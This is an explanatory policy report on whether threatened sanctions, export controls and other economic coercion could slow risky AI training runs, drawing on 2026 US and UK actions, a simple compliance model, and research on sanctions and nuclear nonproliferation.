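# Can threatened sanctions and export controls stop AI developers from accelerating risky training?

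## What would it take for a threat to slow a training run?

Companies build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in training runs, long computations in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model until it performs well. A government that considers a run too dangerous can reason with the developer, legislate, or make threats. Economic threats mostly involve sanctions, which cut a company or country off from trade or finance, or export controls, which restrict what sellers may supply to foreigners. Governments have used both against weapons programmes for decades, but only recently against AI developers, and mostly to protect a military or commercial lead. Any judgement about whether such threats could slow a dangerous training run therefore has to rest partly on related cases.

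Risky training is the training of an AI system that the party making the threat judges likely to produce dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Threats are meant for cases where the developer disagrees with that judgement, since a developer that agreed might hold back without being threatened. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, came close to doing so in November 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to work on security and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited no specific danger, and no outside pressure forced the delay.

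Pretraining, the first stage of training, builds a model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Post-training then refines how the model handles particular tasks. A model can be dangerous before its release, because thieves can copy it and the developer can use it to help build the next one. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told lawmakers that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. He added that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI abilities could outrun people's ability to control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to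 IFP, a US think tank.

### Who could threaten whom, and with what

A government has the most power over companies on its own soil. It can fine them, take them to court or order them to stop, and they cannot quickly move their data centres. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models, a step that the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented.

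The same government has less power over a foreign company. It can withhold only what that company needs from abroad, such as chips, rented computing, customers or banks. It can also put pressure on other governments, either the developer's own or those of the countries where its data centres are located. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for US-based companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

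The US government has the most leverage over the leading US developers but little apparent motive to slow them. President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham sounds far more worried but has much less to withhold.

Of the available penalties, the refusal of a chip licence lies closest to training itself. A US rule that also took effect on 19 November covers remote access, the renting of computing power from chips in someone else's data centre. It applies to certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China and other restricted places. Officials will review requests case by case, and some operators that already provide the service need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing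 could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for superintelligence, is the outlet's term for AI.)

The Entity List is harsher than case-by-case review. It is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods and technology, and officials start from a presumption that they will refuse. In November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six affiliates, out of concern that they were diverting AI chips to China. The difference matters a good deal for a threat because officials who decide case by case can easily reward a company that behaves, whereas a company on the Entity List has to overcome the presumption or get off the list before good behaviour can help it.

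Financial sanctions typically freeze a target's assets and forbid banks and businesses in the sanctioning country to deal with it. They affect everything a company buys or sells through the dollar system, not just chips. Regulators ordinarily use fines, which the European Union's AI Act ties to a developer's worldwide turnover. But fines leave the developer's chips in place, so a rich company may treat them as another cost of the training run.

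Losing market access can hurt more. The June order barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use two of its models without a licence. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it lost all its customers for both models at once. Some American lawmakers also want penalties for individuals. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would punish violations of its limits on advanced AI with up to 20 years in prison, close to the penalties for unlawful nuclear weapons work, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

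### Deterrence, compellence and denial

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, with which a state takes what it wants, from coercion, with which it gets an adversary to choose to hand it over. Coercion depends on harm that the sender (the party making the threat) can still inflict or call off, so a penalty already in force has little influence left unless the sender offers to lift it.

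Deterrence uses a threat to keep the target from starting something. The Sanders-Casar bill would threaten prison to deter people from building superintelligence, which it defines roughly as AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions. Nobody has yet built a system that meets that definition.

Schelling coined the term "compellence" for a threat meant to make the target stop or change something it is already doing. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). US officials accused the companies of distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) without permission. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge as baseless and promised "all necessary measures" to defend its companies, according to the state-run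 Global Times (*China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

Denial takes away the target's means to act, whatever the target decides. The remote access rule is an example. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. According to an unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. A total cut-off may not happen, but if it does and the forecast is right, Moonshot will slow down even if it doesn't choose to.

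The rule that denies Moonshot computing would also become a way to coerce it if Washington promised to restore access in return for pausing a training run. But the reported terms do not tie access to how carefully a Chinese company trains its models, so for now a company has no reason to expect more chips for taking more care.

Scholars usually hold that compellence is harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand for years while the sender does nothing, and a target that heeds it can claim it never meant to act. Compellence needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall. Once the deadline passes, the sender has to follow through or look weak. To comply, the target has to back down in public and write off what it has already spent, and it has to consider whether giving way will invite another demand. In 1990 and 1991, sanctions and then an ultimatum failed to get Iraqi forces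 out of Kuwait. Threats may have kept those forces out of Saudi Arabia in the same months, though it is hard to know whether Saddam Hussein ever meant to go there. Many apparent successes of deterrence are uncertain for the same reason.

A threat against a training run is deterrence before pretraining starts and compellence once the run is under way. Threatening early helps the sender less than this distinction suggests, because a leading developer has bought the chips, hired the staff and promised investors a better model long before the run begins. Even an early threat may therefore feel to its managers like an order to stop.

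### When would a developer comply?

A little arithmetic helps to show what a threat needs. Suppose a developer cares only about money and weighs two options. If it continues the run, it gains G. It also risks a penalty that costs it C. The penalty comes only if the sender detects the run, which has a chance d, and then actually punishes it, which has a chance e. The expected value of continuing is therefore G − d × e × C. If the developer complies, it forgoes G, and it may still suffer the penalty, with a chance a, because the sender mistrusts it or had other reasons all along. The expected value of complying is −a × C. Complying is the better option when

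(d × e − a) × C > G

In an invented example, continuing a training run is worth $2 billion to a developer, and the penalty for continuing is $10 billion. The sender has a 60% chance of detecting the run and a 50% chance of punishing what it detects. If the developer is certain it will not be punished if it complies (a = 0), the expected penalty for continuing is 0.6 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $3 billion. That exceeds the gain, so the developer complies. If it instead expects a 15% chance of the same penalty even when it complies, complying saves it only (0.30 − 0.15) × $10 billion, or $1.5 billion. That is less than the gain, so the developer continues the run because it trusts the sender less, even though the threat is as large and as likely as before.

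In this example, the developer stops complying when a rises above 10%. If the developer puts a at 15%, the sender could restore compliance by raising the penalty above about $13.3 billion. If a reaches 30%, however, no penalty is large enough, because the developer expects to be punished equally often whether or not it complies. Weak detection can also end compliance. With a back at zero, complying is worthwhile only while d stays above 40%. This calculation doesn't cover denial, which removes the option of continuing or makes it less profitable.

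The calculation assumes that a defiant developer's total risk of punishment is d × e, or 30%, but a sender with unrelated grievances might punish the developer for those as well. Suppose those grievances create an independent 15% risk of punishment whether or not the developer complies. Defiance then carries a total risk of 40.5%, compared with 15% for compliance. Complying saves an expected $2.55 billion, so the developer still complies. Mistrust therefore weakens a threat most when compliance itself exposes a company, for example when it must disclose a secret run to prove that it has stopped.

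The formula also leaves out much that influences governments and companies, including pride, domestic politics and misperception. A chief executive or head of state may refuse to be seen yielding even when yielding makes financial sense. Domestic politics may lead a government to shield its developer from the penalty or forbid it to comply. The developer also acts on its own guesses about d, e and a, so it may think a sender is bluffing even when the sender is sure of its own resolve.

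Even the gain, G, is hard to estimate. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "substantial", arguing that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. This suggests that short delays seriously harm a leading developer. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, so investors apparently didn't expect a large loss. This is weak evidence, because it is one day's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, and Amodei's essay covered much else.

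### The evidence, and the missing case

The available evidence all fits the problem of risky training imperfectly. Databases of past sanctions contain many cases, but most concern disputes between states, and the success rates depend heavily on whether the databases include threats that worked before any sanctions were imposed. The history of states that considered nuclear weapons matches the stakes better, although those programmes were slow and government-run, whereas private companies do most AI training and do it fast. US chip controls on China since 2022 involve the right technology, but they have worked mainly by denying access to chips, so they provide little evidence about what would make a developer choose restraint. Formal models of technology races can show which conditions matter, but not how often those conditions hold.

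The most direct evidence would be a case of a government threatening sanctions to slow AI training on safety grounds. A limited search of news reports up to early December 2026 found no such case. Governments make some threats in private, so one may have gone unreported.

The nearest case is the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Mythos was then the company's most capable model and was strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was a version with extra safeguards for the public. According to White House officials cited in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the Trump administration first threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic withdrew the access, but a person close to the company said it did so without the threat, so it is unclear whether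 the threat achieved anything.

Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive told Bessent of concerns that users could jailbreak the models (get around their safeguards). The export controls came the next day. Anthropic said it was complying, but argued that the flaw was minor and that other companies' public models could do the same things (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of what the commerce secretary called "Mythos, Fable, and future models" (*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Hindustan Times).

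*Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (2026), a Townhall article by the AI researcher David Krueger, argues that the order showed a halt to AI development is politically possible. Krueger wrote that people had told him for years it was hopeless, and now a president hostile to regulation had said no to a leading developer. The order supports him in part, since it shows that a government can stop a prized domestic company within hours if it wants to. But the order concerned who could use two finished models, and it did not require Anthropic to slow any training. It also gave the government no practice in persuading a developer outside its jurisdiction.

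Bessent's threat in July did concern training, since distillation is a training method, but its grounds were alleged theft of intellectual property, not safety. Chip controls are only occasionally justified on safety grounds, and not always by governments. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei guessed that export controls might give the United States a two-year lead, and that its developers could use perhaps six months of it to make their systems safe. He acknowledged that the idea might prove futile. Even if it worked, it would slow American training by holding back a rival, without threatening American developers.

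Several proposals would give governments powers they lack, and most concern models that developers have already trained. US House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026 to shut down dangerous models, and senators discussed a bill in September that would let the government block the release of unsafe ones, but the Senate effort had stalled by late October, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. A California state report of 16 November recommended emergency orders to halt models that pose an imminent catastrophic threat, which the state cannot now issue, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on human control of AI in November 2027, and the Associated Press account of his plan mentions no penalty for countries that break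 it.

In his November essay, Amodei called for blocking both the training and deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The Sanders-Casar bill would go further by making companies suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements. Penalties for defying it would include breaking up the company. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

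## How often do threats of sanctions work?

There is no known case of sanctions being threatened to slow AI training on safety grounds, so the obvious source for a base rate is the record of sanctions in other disputes. Political scientists have compiled several such records, and the success rates they report range from under 5% to about two-thirds. Most of that range comes from differences in what each scholar counted, so a success rate is close to useless without an explanation of how it was counted.

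### The dispute over imposed sanctions

For decades the standard source was *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a collection of case studies from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. In the third edition, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 cases from 1914 to 2000 and again concluded that sanctions achieve their aim about a third of the time.

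Most of the debate has been about the 1990 edition, which covered 115 cases. It scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9, which required at least a 3 on both. A case where the sender got everything it wanted but sanctions made only a minor contribution scored 4 × 2 = 8 and counted as a failure. Forty cases were successes, a rate the edition gave as 34% because it counted a few cases twice.

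Both marks are matters of judgement, and Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, judged most of the cases differently. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came first, and no other explanation was more credible. Only five of the 40 successes met all three conditions. He attributed 18 to force, including coups with foreign backing, and found no meaningful concession in eight. He thought six were commercial disputes that did not belong in the count, and he could not decide on the other three. His success rate was therefore just over 4% of all 115 cases, or 6% excluding those he thought were not sanctions at all. Three of the five successes concerned what he called trivial issues, such as Canada's decision not to move its embassy in Israel.

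Some of Pape's corrections are hard to argue with. The 1990 edition credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, although the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and sent warships instead. Other corrections are debatable. Pape attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, but historians often give much of the credit to American pressure on the pound.

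The two sides also asked different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, while Pape asked whether they could work without force. Pape's question is the better one for a government that will not use force against a foreign AI developer. But his answer leaves out trade disputes, where he accepts that economic pressure can be useful. He argues that a government in a trade dispute picks whichever option makes it richer, while in a political dispute it may knowingly accept a loss. A developer that considers only the money when deciding on a training run is closer to the trade case. A government that sees its leading AI company as a source of national power is closer to the political case, where Pape found that sanctions rarely worked.

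### Why visible sanctions mislead

Pape and his opponents both looked almost entirely at sanctions that senders had imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that this biases the count. Both sides lose trade under sanctions, so both do better if they can settle beforehand. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions, and believes they are coming, should concede while they are still only a threat. Because of this selection effect, a list of imposed sanctions will contain too many targets that were never likely to yield.

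By the same logic, nobody would ever impose sanctions if both sides knew everything about each other. In an unpublished 1999 paper, the political scientists Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers built a model to explain why senders do impose them. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) sets out the model in full. It starts after the sender has made its threat, when the target either gives in or holds out. If the target holds out, the sender either backs down or imposes sanctions. If the sender imposes them, the target chooses again whether to give in.

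In an invented example, a government threatens 100 targets. Seventy are soft and would give in once sanctions began to hurt, while 30 are stubborn and would endure them without giving in. The government cannot tell which are which. It gains 3 units if it imposes sanctions on a soft target, loses 1 if it imposes them on a stubborn one, and gets nothing if it backs down.

If all the soft targets gave in immediately, only stubborn ones would be left and the government would have no reason to carry out its threat. Soft targets would notice and start to bluff. But if they all bluffed, the government would gain by punishing everyone, and they would go back to giving in. In the model's equilibrium, ten soft targets hold out alongside the 30 stubborn ones. Imposing sanctions is then worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0 on average, the same as backing down, so the government is willing to do either.

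How often the government punishes holdouts depends on what bluffing is worth to a soft target. Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the target and a short spell of sanctions is worth −1. Bluffing then breaks even if the government punishes half of those who hold out. Of 100 targets, 60 give in before any sanctions begin and 40 hold out. The government sanctions 20 of the 40, and on average five of those 20 give in. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 25%, although 65 of the 100 targets give in.

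Measuring how often threats work requires a list of them, but threats over security are hard to find because both sides may prefer to keep them private. Drezner instead studied 195 cases in which the United States pressed other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection, because official procedures in those fields leave a record of each threat. A case counted as a success only if the target carried out its promises.

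Targets made significant concessions in 66.7% of disputes that ended with a threat alone, compared with 41.7% of those in which the United States went on to impose sanctions. The gap was widest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats worked and none of the seven imposed sanctions did. In environmental disputes, 35 of 38 threats worked, compared with 20 of 38 imposed sanctions. Threats also worked more often than imposed sanctions in trade disputes (56% compared with 33%), but that difference could be due to chance.

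Critics say that disputes over fishing nets and tariffs are easier to win than disputes over security. Drezner replies that harder disputes would lower the success rates of both threats and imposed sanctions, leaving the difference between them intact. This is a reasonable defence of the selection effect, but it gives no reason to expect two-thirds of threats to succeed when a government believes its security is at stake.

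### Counting threats as well

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset is the broadest attempt to record threats as well as imposed sanctions. Its current version, described in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), contains 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened sanctions in the other 567. The United States was the main sender in just under half of all cases. Each case has a single target state and begins when a sender threatens or imposes sanctions, or when a state breaks a law that carries them. A case closes if the sender doesn't mention a threat again for a year.

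The researchers could not establish an outcome for 388 cases, some of which were still going on. The success rate depends on how one treats these cases and on how much a target has to concede for a case to count as a success.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, fully or partly | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
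| The same, plus negotiated settlements | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| Coders judge that the sender got more of what it wanted than the target did | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The lowest figure (27%) and the highest (56%) come from the same data. The higher one also counts 192 settlements as successes, though the sender usually gave something up too, and it excludes every case without a known outcome. Excluding those cases overstates the success rate if long stalemates are common among them, but the lower figure counts recent cases as failures before they had time to finish. TIES also doesn't rate how much the sanctions contributed to each outcome, as the 1990 edition did. Some of its successes may therefore be cases where the target changed course for other reasons, which was Pape's objection.

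Negotiated settlements are particularly hard to judge as successes or failures when the threat concerns a training run. A developer that agrees to extra testing and continues the run has settled with the sender, but the threat succeeded only if the testing dealt with the danger.

Of the 576 successes on the looser definition, 262 (45%) came before the sender imposed any sanctions. A list of imposed sanctions would miss all of these, so the selection effect matters a great deal when judging sanctions as a policy. Morgan (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Sanction threats*, still holds that sanctions look much more useful when threats are considered.

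Sanctions had a higher success rate than threats in Morgan and Kobayashi's analysis of the 625 TIES threats with complete data, which used the strict definition. Of those threats, 134 (21.4%) succeeded before sanctions were imposed. Senders then sanctioned 285 of the targets that held out, and 93 of those (32.6%) gave in. This seems to contradict Drezner.

Much of the contradiction comes from using different denominators. Drezner's 66.7% is the success rate among disputes that ended at the threat stage, so it excludes threats that failed and led to sanctions. Of all 195 threats in his data, 46% worked before sanctions were imposed, only slightly more than the 42% success rate for imposed sanctions. Excluding the TIES threats that led to sanctions, as Drezner does, raises the TIES success rate from 21% to 39%. The success rates in the two sets of disputes still differ, but by less than the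 headline figures suggest.

### Which threats succeed?

Scholars have proposed many explanations for why some sanctions succeed, and their statistical results often conflict because each study controls for different things. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) addressed this by testing every possible combination of 18 factors from earlier research, 262,143 models in all, on an earlier version of TIES. It checked which factors kept the same effect whatever else was in the model, and it counted settlements as successes.

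Both threatened and imposed sanctions succeeded more often when they meant major or severe economic costs for the target, and when the sender worked through an international institution.

In the TIES data, 51% of multilateral efforts succeeded on the strict definition, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. But when Bapat and colleagues included other factors in their models, having more than one sender made no consistent difference. Partners may help mainly because they raise the cost to the target or because they act through an institution that keeps them in line. Governments may also find partners more easily when the demand is modest. A loose group of countries that all dislike a training run should therefore not count on a 51% success rate.

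Threats worked more often when the sender also offered a reward, and less often when the penalty was a restriction on exports. Neither effect was statistically significant in every model, but the direction of each was consistent. If the result on exports is real, it weakens the case for a strategy that relies on chips. The models can't show why threats to restrict exports worked less often, but targets may expect to buy the goods elsewhere.

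Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, tested three explanations for why a threat works. The first is that defying it would be expensive for the target. The second is that the target learns from the threat how determined the sender is, which should be easier between countries with close diplomatic ties. The third is that the sender is under pressure to follow through because voters punish leaders who make empty threats, in which case democracies should make more effective threats.

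Threats were more likely to work when the expected cost was higher. The study rated cost as minor, major or severe, and each step up multiplied the odds of success by about 5.9. A threat with a 20% chance of working at minor cost would have roughly a 59% chance at major cost. Threats also worked more often when the sender had shown strong commitment in earlier disputes. Neither the closeness of the two countries nor the sender's level of democracy had a clear effect on whether threats worked, although both were associated with threats doing better relative to imposed sanctions.

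The 5.9 should be treated with some caution because the test covered 280 cases that all ended without sanctions. It compared threats that worked with failed threats, most of which the sender dropped, and left out targets that defied a costly threat and were punished for it. However, Bapat and colleagues' analysis included those targets and also found that cost was strongly linked to success. Pape had found no link between a target's economic losses and its willingness to concede, but he studied imposed sanctions and had only five clear successes, so he was unlikely to find one.

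Morgan and Kobayashi tested whether senders and targets behave as the bargaining model predicts. One odd prediction is that a sender should impose sanctions less often when they would hurt the target badly, because a target that defies such a threat is probably stubborn. In fact, senders imposed such sanctions more often. The model also predicts that threats work better when the issue matters more to the sender, because the target has more reason to expect punishment. But threats over military action, territory and arms supplies worked less often than others. Morgan and Kobayashi found some support for the prediction that threats work better when sanctions would do the sender little harm, but that support weakened once they controlled for other factors.

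Morgan and Kobayashi concluded that the model is right that threats matter but wrong about why. In their alternative explanation, a government imposes sanctions by passing a law that it must then enforce against the companies that trade. Those companies evade the law or find other customers and suppliers, and once they have done so, they have already borne most of the cost. A target might therefore give in to avoid sanctions but refuse after they begin, because complying would not recover the money already spent. Morgan and Kobayashi offer this as speculation and did not test it. If it is right, a threat against an AI developer is most effective before the developer has arranged to get other chips, and keeping sanctions in place for longer adds little pressure.

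Their data also suggest that threats worked more often when the sender stated clearly what the target had to change. An order not to start any training run above a given amount of compute is much clearer than a demand to develop AI responsibly.

It is unclear whether high stakes make threats of sanctions more or less effective. Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats over security issues were less successful. Bapat and colleagues, who defined high stakes more broadly to include human rights and weapons proliferation, found that threats were more successful over high-stakes issues, but that sanctions policies as a whole were more successful over low-stakes ones. These findings are hard to reconcile, so a government that regards a training run as a matter of survival should not assume that the high stakes will make its threat more effective.

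### How far does this carry over to training runs?

Trade disputes make up 48% of TIES, and many of the other cases are unlike anything in AI. TIES also counts each target separately, so one policy can produce dozens of cases. For example, 71 cases, about 5% of the dataset, are American threats made between 2000 and 2005 against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court. The United States wanted those countries to sign agreements exempting Americans from prosecution. An overall success rate therefore depends partly on which campaigns senders happened to run.

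All the targets are states. TIES records whether a sender aimed its sanctions at particular interests, such as political leaders, the military or business, but Bapat and colleagues found that this made no consistent difference. Even those sanctions were meant to change a government's behavior. A company is in some ways easier to coerce, because it can go bankrupt and has shareholders who care about money. But it can also ask its government for protection, which turns the dispute into one between states.

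TIES counts only restrictions that come with a demand. It excludes export controls meant only to keep chips away from a rival, so its success rates don't measure how well such controls work. The data also stop in 2005, before there was any large market for AI chips or rented AI computing. The researchers had planned to continue to 2010 but found the information on recent cases too patchy.

Speed may be the biggest difference between these cases and a threat against an AI developer. About half of the cases with known end dates finished within a year, and three-quarters within 2.7 years. A trade concession is still worth having after two years, but a developer that gives in that late has probably finished the run and may have trained the next model too. So the 21% of threats that worked before sanctions began is a better guide here than the 56% that includes settlements and concessions made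 under sanctions. Even the 21% is a rough guide at best, because a threat backed by control of scarce chips could cost a developer far more than the typical threat in TIES cost its target.

The dataset also leaves out standing threats that nobody tests. American law threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism or explodes a nuclear device, but TIES has no entry for the countries that never do either. Morgan and colleagues had good reason to leave these countries out, since most were never going to do these things and counting each as a success would make threats look almost infallible. But some may have held back because of the threat, and TIES would miss those successes.

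Mangini (2024), in *How effective is trade conditionality?*, notes that states often receive a threat only after they have done something wrong. The selection effect therefore begins before the first threat, because a study of threats and sanctions starts with targets that the general rule had failed to deter. The same problem would arise in evaluating a law that set a compute threshold and promised penalties for crossing it. A dataset like TIES would record developers who crossed the threshold as new cases but omit those who stayed below it because of the law. To find out whether the law worked, researchers would have to identify the developers who had wanted to cross the threshold and see what stopped them.

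## Did the threat of sanctions keep states from seeking nuclear weapons?

Since the late 1970s, American law has threatened penalties against countries that take certain steps towards a nuclear weapon. This is probably the closest historical parallel to a law against risky training, because it is a standing threat meant mainly to keep a technical programme from starting. TIES leaves out the successes of this kind of threat.

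Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, concluded in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions rarely stopped nuclear weapons programmes already under way but deterred other states from starting one.

### How the threat became credible

Before China's first nuclear test in 1964, the United States rarely used sanctions against countries seeking the bomb, and even considered helping France build one. India's 1974 test alarmed Congress, partly because the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A 1976 amendment ended most American aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment technology without accepting international inspections. Congress added reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel, in 1977. A 1978 law allowed nuclear exports only to countries that accepted inspections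 at all their nuclear sites. Presidents could still waive the penalties, but now had to justify doing so.

Miller argues that a government that depends on the United States and believes its threat of sanctions will not start a nuclear weapons programme. Because of this selection effect, the United States should mostly sanction governments that depend on it very little, and those sanctions should usually fail.

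He tested the argument using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a list he compiled of American nonproliferation sanctions. He measured a country's dependence on the United States by their trade, the American aid it received and the American troops on its soil. After the laws of the late 1970s, dependent states were less likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. The pattern held when he controlled for membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

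Sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases (14%) once a programme had begun, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book with his reply. That is less than half the success rate of imposed sanctions in Morgan and Kobayashi's broader data. New programmes also became rarer, with nearly a dozen started between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of him. The coding in his later work suggests at least three since 1980, in Iraq, Iran and Syria, but none of those states was firmly aligned with the United States.

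Very few states ever start a nuclear weapons programme, so even fifty years of worldwide data contains few cases. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, used a similar dataset covering 1954 to 2000. It has 6,198 observations, each of one country in one year, but the percentages he reports imply only 15 starts. In one of that study's models, removing Iran alone cut the main estimate by about a quarter. The 2014 result cannot rest on many more starts than this, so a good deal of the argument has to depend on case histories.

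### Taiwan gives way

Taiwan began working towards a bomb in the late 1960s, before American law threatened any penalty for it. In the 1970s it also started building nuclear power stations. It imported more than 80% of its energy, mostly as oil, and its plans to change that relied on enriched uranium from the United States.

Under pressure from the United States, Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing. American officials remained suspicious and made further demands in 1977, with nuclear supplies at stake, and Taiwan accepted them. According to an account that Miller cites, most of the Taiwanese officials who met that year to discuss a reply favoured accepting. Nuclear plants would soon provide half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea abandoned its programme in the same period under similar American pressure and a Canadian threat to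 withhold reactors.

Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence as well as its fuel, and Miller acknowledges that threats to withdraw protection and aid played a key part in both countries' decisions. The United States also had to back its threat with years of checking after 1977. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, which concluded that Taiwan had resumed secret work on plutonium and made it shut down a research reactor.

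In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) argues that a credible threat can halt a programme under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan fits this account because it started its programme before the sanctions laws existed. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in the Saunders and colleagues roundtable, offers other explanations for why Taiwan held out at first. It may have believed the early threats but feared that Washington would abandon it anyway, or expected to keep the work secret. Miller concedes that he had few documents from inside the governments he studied and often had to infer their beliefs from their actions.

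### Pakistan carries on

Pakistan launched its programme in January 1972, weeks after losing a war to India. It later agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and the United States demanded an end to the sale. Pakistan refused, so Washington cut aid in 1977. The cut did not change Pakistan's position, but France gave in to pressure and pulled out the following year. By then Pakistan was also secretly using parts from European companies to build a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, which could give it a bomb without a reactor or the French plant.

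The United States cut aid again in 1979 because of the enrichment work. That December, Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. It waived the sanctions and sent billions of dollars in aid over the next decade while the weapons programme continued. It did not cut the aid off again until 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. By then Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

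Pakistan had relatively little to lose from US sanctions in the 1970s, because the United States had restricted arms sales to it for most of the previous decade. In the 1980s it had much more to lose, but by then the United States needed Pakistan too, and the threat was no longer believable. Aid might have served as a reward for stopping its nuclear program, but Andrew Coe points out in the same roundtable that Pakistan expected to receive it either way. A government that threatens an AI developer would face the same difficulty if it also wanted the developer's models for its army or a trade deal with the developer's home state.

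### Why civil reactors made threats stronger

Miller's 2017 study found little evidence for the common fear that nuclear power spreads nuclear weapons by training scientists and producing plutonium. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had power reactors in operation or under construction and never sought a bomb. Of the states that sought one after 1954, four of the nine with a civil nuclear programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. States with civil programmes were not clearly more likely to seek weapons once Miller accounted for wealth and industrial capacity.

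His explanation is that a civil nuclear programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder to pursue, because other countries can withhold supplies the programme needs. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. All but one of the 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to attach conditions to their exports.

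Sweden drifted into this kind of dependence. In the late 1940s it planned a civil programme that would yield plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using them for military purposes would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. Swedish officials then found that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States was deliberately keeping the price of this fuel low, and supplied it on condition of inspections. Sweden never built a bomb, though it also had other reasons not to.

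Civil programmes also attract spies and inspectors. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated progress 15% of the time when the country had a civil programme and 52% when it did not. A weapons programme was also more likely to be under American sanctions in a given year if the country had a civil programme (29% compared with 9%).

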